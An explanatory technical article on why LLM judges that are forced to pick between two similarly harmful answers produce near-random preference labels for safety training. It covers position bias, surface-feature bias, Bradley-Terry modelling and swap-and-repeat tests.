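# Near-random labels from LLM judges forced to choose between two equally harmful answers

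## How an LLM judge's choice between two answers becomes a training label

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons. A person or a model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the developer stores the pick as a preference label, which marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". An LLM judge is a language model that assesses other models' answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) surveys the ways of using one. The judge may see one answer at a time or several together, and it may return a score, a ranking or a selection. In a forced choice, the judge sees two answers and may reply only "A is better" or "B is better".

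Forcing a judge to choose causes little trouble when one answer is clearly better. But the judge must also pick a winner when the answers are about equally good or bad, and that choice still becomes a training label. Pairs of bad answers are common in safety data because developers collect it by sending harmful requests to models that still comply with them.

### From a prompt to a stored record

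*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a large safety dataset, includes a pair of answers that illustrates the problem. The user announces a plan to steal classified information and asks for the best way into a government database. Both answers comply, suggesting phishing emails first and then software vulnerabilities, in about the same detail. Answer A adds a remark about avoiding detection, and answer B adds one about deceiving staff. The annotators marked both answers unsafe, in the same two harm categories (national security and cybercrime) and at the highest of three severity levels.

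Constitutional AI is the method Anthropic used in 2022 to replace human harmlessness labels with a model's labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from 182,831 red-team prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two answers from the assistant they were training, then pasted the conversation and both answers into a multiple-choice question for a separate judge model. One version of the question is "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", followed by an instruction to choose what a wise and friendly person would be more likely to say. Options (A) and (B) come next, then the words "The answer is:", which the judge completes.

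A sensible reply to the phishing pair might be that the two answers are equally harmful, but the format has no option (C) for saying so. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such questions and drew one at random for each pair, but the judge has to pick a winner in all 16. The advice about the wise person doesn't help much either, since no wise person would give either answer.

If the judge completes the line with (B), answer B goes into the "chosen" field and answer A into the "rejected" field, next to the prompt. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, write the finished record as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, which doesn't include how close the decision was. Bai and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities for the two letters, which hold more information than the letter alone.

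Developers use these records in two main ways. They can train a reward model to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones, and then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model without a reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Some pipelines use a judge's verdicts to train reward models, then use those models to label data for DPO. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare pairs of answers for harmlessness and for helpfulness, showing each pair in both orders. They trained one reward model on each set of verdicts. The two models then scored nine candidate answers for each of 53,101 prompts that combine text and an image, and the researchers used those scores to pick the "chosen" answers in the DPO data. A verdict on one pair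 can therefore affect the labels on pairs that the judge never saw.

Before LLM judges, crowdworkers made the same kind of choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's workers saw two answers at each turn and picked the more harmful one. They could also state how strong their preference was, and Anthropic left out every comparison at the weakest strength, which must have removed some of the near-ties. It treated the remaining comparisons as binary and weighted them equally. Constitutional AI had no such cut, since Bai and colleagues report exactly one AI-labelled comparison for each of their 182,831 prompts.

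Some current judges can declare a tie. The reply format in *Two to Tango* (2026) accepts "A", "B" or "Tie". But the judge prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) calls for a choice, and makes helpfulness the deciding criterion when two answers are equally harmless.

### Where pairs of unsafe answers come from

In a both-unsafe pair, each answer breaks the safety policy when assessed alone. A mixed pair has one safe answer and one unsafe answer. The number of each in a dataset depends mostly on the prompts and the model that answers them.

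Red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to elicit harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives two reasons for showing the attacker two answers per turn: it doubles the chances of catching harmful behaviour, and it produces labelled pairs for training. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, the conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so later turns started from a more harmful conversation than earlier ones.

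Both answers usually come from the same model or from closely related models. Bai and colleagues did this deliberately because they expected training to go better if the reward model learned from answers like those it would later score. As a side effect, harmful prompts that the model usually complies with produce many both-unsafe pairs. If the model complies with a prompt in 80% of samples, and the two samples are independent, then 64% of the pairs for that prompt are both-unsafe, 32% are mixed and 4% contain two safe answers. If it always complies, every pair is both-unsafe.

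The assistant in Constitutional AI was trained on its own corrected answers before it produced any pairs, which presumably made pairs of two unsafe answers rarer. Ji and colleagues used less guarded models, which they made by fine-tuning base Llama models on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Most of the prompts came from other models that had been instructed to write questions a language model should not answer. To get variety, they sampled ten candidates for the second answer, used a sentence-embedding model to pick the three least similar in meaning to the first answer, discarded garbled text, and drew from what remained. This filter selects for differences in content and phrasing but does nothing to make one answer safer than the other, and the dataset still includes the phishing pair.

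### Safer does not mean safe

A judge asked "which is less harmful?" assesses the relative safety of two answers, and the preference label records only that judgment. It does not record absolute safety, which is how safe a single answer is when measured against a policy or a scale. This makes little difference in a mixed pair, where only one answer is safe, because the safer answer is also safe. When both answers are unsafe, the "chosen" field holds an answer that the developer would never want the model to give.

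*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents with a pairwise judge, points out that such a judge needs no absolute rubric. It can also separate two acceptable runs that a judge looking at one run at a time would label identically. Absolute ratings can also be inconsistent. Anthropic had crowdworkers rate how successfully they had elicited harmful output on a scale from 0 to 4, and Bai and colleagues warn that different workers may use such a scale differently. But a judge that can separate two acceptable runs can also separate two unacceptable ones, and the slightly less bad run then gets the higher reward.

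The field name "chosen" makes it easy to miss that the preferred answer may be harmful. Kumar and colleagues define y⁺ as the safe answer and y⁻ as the unsafe one, and many people read "chosen" and "rejected" the same way. Yet they report that in PKU-SafeRLHF the chosen answer is only the safer of the two and is often harmful itself. Ji and colleagues store a safe/unsafe flag for each answer separately from the preference, but the flags are lost when someone converts the data to triples of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. *Suan* (2026) uses the more careful method of building its DPO pairs from the flags.

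A developer who scores answers one at a time can check both whether an answer is safe and whether it is safer than another. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scores four sampled answers per prompt for safety from 1 to 5. A prompt yields training pairs only if its best answer scores above 3 and beats the worst by at least 1 point. Two phishing guides would presumably both score near the bottom, so they would not become a training pair. *ContraSafe-VL* uses a looser rule that produces a pair for every prompt. The chosen answer has the highest weighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness among nine candidates, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other eight. The rule as Wu and colleagues state it has no minimum harmlessness score, so if all nine answers were harmful, one would still be labeled "chosen".

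Human experts' choices can be just as uninformative about safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians picked the better of two medical answers and also rated both on several safety criteria. In 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one. For accuracy and agreement with guidelines, the chosen answer scored no better in 39.0% of votes but strictly worse in only 2.1%, so most of those 39.0% were ties. Someone who saw only the votes could not have known this.

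### Clear winners, near-equal pairs and contested pairs

The quality gap of a pair is how much better one answer is than the other on the criterion the judge is applying. A pair has a clear winner if the gap is large and people agree on which answer is better. A near-equal pair has a gap close to zero. In a contested pair, people have firm but opposite preferences. For example, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one answer refuses while the other provides them. All three kinds of pair produce the same kind of record, with one answer chosen and the other rejected.

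Two answers can both be unsafe without being equally harmful. The annotation guidelines of Ji and colleagues include a question about protesting against the government, with two unsafe answers. One plans an armed overthrow, while the other proposes demonstrations stirred up with fake accounts and misleading posts. The second is clearly less harmful, and a label that records this is informative even though nobody should train a model to give either answer. Two safe answers can also be nearly equal in harmlessness. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared finished models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so they had people rate each answer's harmlessness separately instead of comparing pairs. They kept pairwise labels for training on the same task.

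The two phishing answers may well be almost equally harmful, but the dataset still labels B as less harmful (and A as more helpful). The guidelines require annotators to say which answer is safer even when both have the same severity level, unless the contents are highly similar. A's remark about detection may have decided the choice. The preference field looks the same as it does for the armed overthrow example.

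In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well an LLM judge tells these situations apart. They took two datasets of ordinary chat answers in which several people had judged each pair, sorted the pairs by how much those people agreed, and counted how often the LLM judge picked a winner when it was also allowed to call a tie.

| How people judged the pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
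|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when people were sharply split as when they agreed. It did so less often when people saw a tie, particularly on MultiPref, but still picked one in roughly half of those pairs. Under forced choice, every figure in the table would be 100%, which would hide even this difference.

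### What "near-random" means

A near-random label is a preference label whose direction carries almost no information about which answer is better. In terms of probability, the judge is about as likely to pick A when A is better as when B is better:

P(label = A | A is better) ≈ P(label = A | B is better)

A label is no evidence of which answer is better if the judge is equally likely to give it whichever answer is better. For example, if A and B start with even odds of being the better answer, a label from a judge that picks A 70% of the time regardless of quality leaves the odds even. A label from a judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time, regardless of position, moves them to 9 to 1 in favor of the answer it picked.

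All of this can happen even if the judge behaves consistently. A judge that always picks the answer shown first will return the same verdict on the phishing pair every time if the order stays the same, and both probabilities above equal 1. Its labels are repeatable but contain no information about harm. This is an extreme case of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in one of the two positions.

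A judge's stylistic preferences can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of refusals on which people disagreed and found that the judge consistently preferred some kinds of refusal. When only one of the two encouraged the user to seek professional help, that refusal won 77% of the comparisons and lost 12%. Because people disagreed about these pairs, the labels still carried some information about whose preferences the judge shared. But if a judge compares two phishing guides and has an equally consistent preference for, say, a more polite tone, it will favour the politer guide in either order, whether or not that guide is less harmful.

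## Why the verdict says little when two answers are nearly equal

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, is a simple description of how a judge chooses between two answers. It gives each answer a score on the criterion being judged, such as harmlessness. If the scores are s_A and s_B, then

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The probability that the judge picks A depends only on the quality gap, s_A − s_B, so it is the same for two terrible answers with a gap of 0.1 as for two excellent ones. The judge picks A 95% of the time if the gap is 3, 73% if it is 1, and 52.5% if it is 0.1. A more discerning judge puts the same answers further apart on this scale, so fewer of its pairs are nearly equal, but it still picks each answer half the time when the gap is zero.

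Biases are easier to add to the model when it is written in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A winning equal the quality gap.

### Adding position bias

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, add a term for the order of the answers. They write θ for the judge's preference for A over B, and β for its position bias. A positive β favours the answer in first place and a negative β favours the one in second place. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds of A winning are

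2θ + 2β when A comes first
2θ − 2β when B comes first

Swapping the positions of the two answers leaves the preference θ unchanged but reverses the effect of position bias, which helps A in one order and hurts A in the other. Because of the factor of 2, a θ of 0.05 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.1.

For three judges that compared news summaries, the researchers estimated β at −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three favored the second summary, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash only barely did. Suppose GPT-4o-mini must choose between answers A and B, and A is very slightly better, with θ = 0.05. If A comes first, the log-odds that it wins are 0.1 − 1.14 = −1.04, and A wins 26% of the time. If B comes first, they are 0.1 + 1.14 = 1.24, and A wins 78% of the time. If the order is random, A wins about 52% of the time.

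| β | θ | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Better answer wins in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 | 0.05 | 26% | 78% | 52% |
| −0.57 | 1.5 | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| −2.35 | 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| −2.35 | 1.5 | 15% | over 99.9% | 58% |

With GPT-4o-mini's bias, the order of the answers strongly affects verdicts on the near-equal pair but has fairly little effect on the clear one. With Claude Haiku 4.5's bias, order determines nearly every verdict on the near-equal pair and also makes many verdicts on the clear pair wrong.

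These percentages determine how much someone should learn from a label. Suppose A and B start with even odds of being the better answer, and they were shown in a random order that nobody recorded. A label from the judge in the second row moves the odds to about 12 to 1. On a near-equal pair, a label from the same judge moves them to only 1.08 to 1, which is why the previous section called such a label near-random.

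Recording the order of the answers helps with clear pairs. If the judge in the last row picks the first answer, against its bias, the odds move to about 340 to 1 in that answer's favour, but if it picks the second, they move only to 1.2 to 1. The usual record of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer doesn't distinguish these two cases. On a near-equal pair, knowing the order adds little, because even a verdict against the bias moves the odds only to 1.2 to 1.

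The model predicts that a fixed push will mostly overturn close calls, and some direct evidence supports this. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges that return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. They swapped the answers or added irrelevant cues, such as a note that most people prefer one of them. In pooled results from ten of their twelve tests, these changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

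### Noise, order and surface features

When two answers are too close in quality for the judge to separate them, its verdict could depend on chance, the order of the answers, or a surface feature of the text such as length or tone.

A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same judge can pick different winners on different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong answers and also score each answer separately. The average difference between the two scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both often named a winner. The scores averaged above 9, so they may have been too close together to show real differences. A developer can remove most of the variation between runs by making the judge always give its most probable verdict, but if that verdict had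 a probability of 51%, the label becomes repeatable without becoming more informative.

A judge with position bias errs towards one of the two positions. If the developer randomizes the order, these errors don't favour any kind of answer. The model that later trains on the labels can't learn the position bias, because its training data doesn't show which answer came first. But the errors can favour one kind of answer if the order depends on where the answers came from. For example, if an older model's answer always comes first, a judge that favours the second position will favour the newer model, and training can pick up whatever distinguishes the newer model's writing.

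Surface features stay with an answer when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge has no position bias, but a polite tone adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. In a near-equal pair with θ = 0.05, the less harmful answer wins 75% of the time if only it is polite and 29% of the time if only the other answer is. If politeness is unrelated to harm, these two cases are equally common and the judge is right 52% of the time, the same accuracy as GPT-4o-mini in the position-bias example.

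The labels are still worse for training than coin flips, because the judge picks the polite answer in 73% of these pairs. Coin-flip labels are unrelated to the text, and their errors tend to cancel as the dataset grows. The judge's labels favor politeness, so a reward model can predict them better by learning to reward it. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes this pattern easier to learn.

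Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested for this kind of preference in safety judgments. They paired answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other unsafe topics with copies that were identical except for an apology at the start. In one example, the copy apologizes, says that a chatbot cannot respond, and then gives the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The judges could call a tie, which was always the right verdict. The apologetic copy's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 83 points with GPT-4o. Command R Plus called almost every pair a tie, and Command R preferred the answer without the apology by 49 points.

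The apology mattered much less in ordinary pairs, where the answers came from two different models. Adding it to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. This is roughly what the choice model predicts, since the same bias affects the verdict more when the answers are equal in quality. Position bias, by contrast, was generally weaker in the pairs of copies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the judges easily recognized the answers as identical. Under forced choice, they would still have had to pick one.

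Those judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones have improved more at ignoring the order of the answers than at ignoring surface features. Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges from 2026 and found that swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those expected to change by chance. But these judges reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as two older judges did. Some of the reaction to tone could be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear.

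The evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on ordinary chat answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared answers with equal content and found that GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate one every time. Obvious filler, however, counted against an answer. Judges may respond more to the appearance of substance than to the number of words.

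A strong enough preference for surface features can also outweigh a real difference in quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) looks at pairs of maths answers from two models, one correct and one wrong. When the correct answer came from the weaker model, judges often picked it less than 20% of the time. The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong.

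### Why forced choices hide ties

Someone with a large set of forced-choice labels might hope to work out afterwards how many of the pairs were really ties. The first of two propositions in *BayesJudge* shows that this is impossible from the labels alone. Suppose a judge would call a tie with probability u if it could, and would otherwise pick A with probability q. Its three verdicts then have the probabilities

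P(tie) = u
P(A) = (1 − u)q
P(B) = (1 − u)(1 − q)

If the data contain only the verdicts for A or B, the share that went to A is

(1 − u)q / [(1 − u)q + (1 − u)(1 − q)] = q

The tie probability u cancels out, so a judge that never rates the answers as tied produces the same split as one that does so 90% of the time. No statistical method can tell the two judges apart from these data.

This version of the argument assumes that the ties are simply missing. In a real forced choice, the judge turns each of them into an A or a B. If a is the share of ties that become A, then the observed share of A is

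P(A) + a × P(tie)

Many combinations of P(A) and P(tie) give the same share of verdicts for A. If ties are broken evenly (a = ½), a 50/50 split fits a judge that sees a tie every time, but it also fits one that firmly favours A in half its judgments and B in the other half. Similarly, an even split among several judges could mean that they all see a tie or that they firmly disagree. A lopsided split doesn't rule out ties either. If a judge breaks 70% of its ties in favour of the politer answer, a pair on which it always sees a tie will produce a 70/30 split.

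In a simulation, researchers replaced every tie with a random A or B and then tried to estimate the original tie probabilities. After 1,000 comparisons, their estimates were still about 10 percentage points too low on average and were no longer improving. When the labels included ties, this error disappeared. Real preference data usually provide less information than the simulation, which had labels from several judges for each pair. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't show how the verdicts would split.

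Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They suppose that a rater first decides which options are reasonable and then picks one of them. Even if raters make no mistakes, we can't tell from their picks how often they found more than one option reasonable unless each such combination is offered as its own option. For a choice between two answers, this means adding an "either would be reasonable" option and telling raters to use it whenever it applies.

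### What judging in both orders recovers

Position bias is easier to deal with. The second proposition in *BayesJudge* uses the fact that β changes sign when the answers swap places. Write ℓ_AB for the log-odds of A winning when A comes first, and ℓ_BA for the log-odds of A winning when B comes first. Adding the two equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ:

θ = (ℓ_AB + ℓ_BA) / 4
β = (ℓ_AB − ℓ_BA) / 4

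In the GPT-4o-mini example, the log-odds were −1.04 in the first order and 1.24 in the second. Their sum, 0.20, gives θ = 0.05, and their difference, −2.28, gives β = −0.57. The first order alone doesn't determine these values, because −1.04 also fits a judge with no position bias and a moderate preference for B (θ = −0.52). Allowing ties doesn't change the calculation, because the probability of a tie cancels in the odds of A against B.

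The formulas need the judge's probabilities, and many judges return only a letter. The same algebra still works on counts from many pairs. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent apart from θ and β, the odds that the first position wins both times, rather than the second position winning both times, are

e^(2θ + 2β) × e^(−2θ + 2β) = e^(4β)

Because the preference cancels out, pairs with different quality gaps can be counted together. GPT-4o-mini picked the first summary in both orders for 27 pairs and the second in both orders for 273. This gives β = ¼ ln(27/273) ≈ −0.58, very close to the estimate from the full method. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the counts were 1 and 794, which gives −1.67 instead of −2.35. An estimate that depends on a single pair is imprecise, so the size of this judge's bias is less certain than it might appear from the published figure. This matters little for near-equal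 pairs, because with β = −1.67 and θ = 0.05 the better answer still wins only 4% of the time in one order and 97% in the other.

When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, the odds that it picked A rather than B are e^(4θ), whatever the position bias. For θ = 1.5, the odds are about 400 to 1. For θ = 0.05, they are 1.2 to 1, so a consistent verdict favors the better answer only 55% of the time.

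Swapping the two answers doesn't remove the effect of surface features, and Xu and colleagues prove that this effect can't be separated from quality using pairwise verdicts alone. Suppose we raise the quality score of every polite answer by some amount and reduce the judge's assumed preference for politeness by the same amount. Every predicted probability stays the same, so we can't tell from the verdicts which description is right. More data doesn't help either. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit didn't change at all as the researchers varied the assumed size of the surface preference, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The θ estimated from a swap is therefore the judge's overall preference, including its preference for politeness, and not a clean measure of which answer is less harmful.

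To test whether a feature affects a judge's choice, researchers can write the same content in two versions, with and without the feature, and have the judge compare them. Because the content is equal, any consistent preference must come from the feature. This requires control over the wording of the answers, which someone auditing an existing dataset may not have.

### What the model assumes

The position-bias algebra assumes that order shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount and that no other bias depends on order. The worked example also applies the β from *BayesJudge*, where judges could declare ties, to forced choice. This assumes that a judge would break its ties in the same proportions as it splits its other verdicts, and that a bias measured on news summaries carries over to other answers, including harmful ones.

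The most doubtful assumption is that each judge has one constant β. Other researchers have measured the same two judges on other material. This table lists half the values that Xu and colleagues report, because they define the position term without the factor of 2.

| Material | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (*BayesJudge*) | β = −0.57 | β = −2.35 |
| Answers made of true and false statements (Xu and colleagues) | β = −0.42 | β = 0.025 |
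| Chat answers (Norman and colleagues) | 4.7 points from an even split between positions | 4.1 points from an even split between positions |
| 29 closely matched pairs (Yagubyan) | First answer won the majority on 21 pairs | Not tested |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look because Norman and colleagues average over all kinds of pairs, including those with clear winners. A judge with β = −0.57 would be only 6 points from an even split on pairs with θ = 1.5, so their figure for GPT-4o-mini is compatible with the one from the summaries. Yagubyan's result is harder to reconcile because it shows a bias in the opposite direction, although the sample of 29 pairs is small.

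The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly conflict. With β = −2.35, it would be 42 points from an even split on the same clear pairs, but the two other studies found almost no position bias. The difference may come from the material or from the prompt, which in the summary experiment required a single letter and no explanation. Either way, a β measured on one task is a poor guide to how the same judge will behave on another.

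A developer who can read the judge's probabilities for the two letters, as Bai and colleagues did, can check whether β is constant across pairs. The formulas for θ and β apply to each pair separately, so each pair gives its own estimate of β, and the developer can see whether the estimates cluster around one value. A developer who sees only the letters gets just two verdicts per pair and has to assume that β is constant across the pairs in the count.

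## Testing a judge by swapping the order and repeating the question

A developer without access to a judge's probabilities can estimate them by having it judge the same pair several times. The swap test presents the pair in both orders and checks whether the same answer wins. Repeating each order then shows how much the verdict varies by chance. Neither step needs human labels, and together they find many of the pairs on which the judge doesn't consistently favor either answer.

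### Running the test

The developer gives the judge each pair several times with A first and several times with B first, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The count should record which answer won, because the letter in the judge's reply refers to a different answer after the swap. With three runs per order, the results might look like this:

| A's wins when A comes first | A's wins when B comes first | Result |
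|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Stable: A wins whatever the order |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Order-driven: the first position always wins |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Order-driven: the second position always wins |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Unstable: the verdict changes within the same order |

Some pairs fall in between. If A wins all three runs when it comes second but only one of three when it comes first, the judge probably has a mild preference for A and a bias towards the second position. A strict rule would count this pair as unstable.

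One run per order is too few to classify a single pair. Suppose a pair passes only when the same answer wins every run. If the judge's verdicts are coin flips, half of the pairs will still pass with one run per order. More runs reject more of these pairs, but also more pairs on which the judge has a real preference. The next table shows this trade-off for a judge with no position bias.

| Runs per order | Calls per pair | 50/50 pairs that pass | 90/10 pairs that pass |
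|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 6 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

A looser rule that allows one dissenting verdict out of six keeps 89% of the 90/10 pairs, but also 22% of the 50/50 pairs. Which rule is better depends on whether the developer would rather lose some good labels or keep some near-random ones.

A single run per order is more useful for measuring the judge across many pairs. If chance alone reversed the verdicts, the judge would choose the first position both times about as often as the second. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini chose the first position both times for 27 pairs and the second for 273, so chance could explain roughly 54 of those 300 reversals at most, and the order must explain the rest. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 38 and 68, so chance could explain most of the reversals. The totals don't show which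 individual verdicts changed by chance.

### What the test costs

Each run of the test takes two calls per pair, one in each order. Constitutional AI used one comparison for each of its 182,831 prompts, so testing that dataset with three runs would take about 1.1 million calls. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report an average input of 1,911 tokens for one set of comparisons. At that length, the input would cost about $300 with a model priced at $0.15 per million tokens, and about $10,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Norman and colleagues list at $5 per million in April 2026.

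A developer can save calls by alternating the order of the two answers and stopping as soon as a verdict differs from the first one. A pair that the judge labels at random then takes about three calls on average instead of six. Stable pairs still take all six, and stopping early often leaves it unclear whether order or chance caused the disagreement.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, simulated a similar saving in calls for a judge that scores answers one at a time and picks the best of four. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls per prompt and raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, took 7.7 calls and reached 51.0%. Averaging five scores for every answer removed most of the ties for first place but raised accuracy by only three percentage points.

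### How often a repeated verdict changes

Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each of 29 pairs 50 times, randomizing the order on every run. The flip rate of a pair is the share of runs that didn't return its most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. Each judge had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% only because the judges could also call a tie.

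Because the order varied between runs, these flip rates mix position bias with chance. A judge that always picks the first answer and a judge that guesses would both split their verdicts on a pair about 25 to 25. Keeping the two orders separate would also have helped explain why GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan reads this as position bias, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

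A majority vote over repeated runs makes the verdict steadier. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. For the 15 least steady pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

Voting is a poor use of calls for near-equal pairs. If a judge picks one answer 52.5% of the time, that answer needs about 1,100 runs to have a 95% chance of winning the majority, and the result would show only a slight preference. An auditor needs to know that the judge has no firm preference, and six calls are usually enough to show that.

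Rewording the judge's instructions can also change a verdict. Yagubyan tested two judges on ten pairs, using two versions of the instructions with the same meaning. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. A pair that looks stable under one wording may therefore be unstable under another.

### Why temperature zero hides instability

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but no more informative. In Yagubyan's experiment, a temperature of zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably came from small differences in how the servers ran the computation.

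Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, all at temperature zero, and the two with the strongest position bias were almost perfectly repeatable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Yet the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero, together with a swap test. At that setting, though, differences between runs come mostly from the servers, so a developer looking for near-equal pairs should repeat the question at a higher temperature.

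The swap test still works at temperature zero, but it misses near-equal pairs if the judge has little position bias. In the model from the previous section, where θ is the judge's preference and β its position bias, the same answer wins in both orders whenever |θ| > |β|. For a near-equal pair with θ = 0.05, a judge with β = −0.57 reverses its verdict after the swap, so the test detects the pair, but a judge with β = 0.02 picks A in both orders every time, so the test misses it. At temperature 1, the second judge would pick A only 53% of the time in one order and 51% in the other, so a few repeats would usually produce conflicting verdicts.

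Repeating the question at a higher temperature helps only if the judge's probabilities reflect its real uncertainty, and often they don't. Landesberg compared a judge's probabilities with reference labels on 490 pairs. In the group where the judge gave A an average probability of 98%, repeated runs would make its verdicts look very stable, but A was better only 61% of the time.

### Swap tests on newer judges

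Some recent judges have very little position bias on average. Norman and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons, with the models' reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.6's choices were 0.4 percentage points from an even split between positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 3.8 points away, and GPT-5.4's were 8.3. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies whether citations sway judges, swapping the order changed the win rate of answers with citations by 2.7 points when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

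A judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can have an average bias near zero and still reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.8 points from an even split in the tests by Norman and colleagues. In *WARP* (2026), a paper on generating text about public opinion, 46% of its comparisons ended as ties under a rule that counts every order-dependent verdict as a tie. The paper attributes the ties to position bias. Near-equal answers could produce as many ties even if the bias were weak, so the tie rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

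Averages over many tasks can also hide reversals, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026), which has a judge compare coding agents, swapped the order for one closely matched pair of agents and one pair with a clear difference. All five of its metrics still had the same direction after the swap. This is reassuring for someone ranking agents, but less so for someone building a preference dataset, which stores individual verdicts.

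### Reversals and the quality gap

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. They had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions in both orders and instructed it not to let the order affect its verdict. When it compared the chatbot Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, which was similarly good, the two verdicts conflicted on 37 questions (46.3%). When it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B, they conflicted on only 4 (5.0%). Conflicts were common when GPT-4's own scores for the two answers differed by at most 1 point out of 10, and rare when they differed by 3 or more.

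Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time for the most unequal pair of models they tested, 67.5% for the closest pair, and 65% when both answers came from the same model. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran more than 150,000 comparisons with 15 judges. They report that the quality gap between answers strongly affects position bias, while prompt length has only a weak effect.

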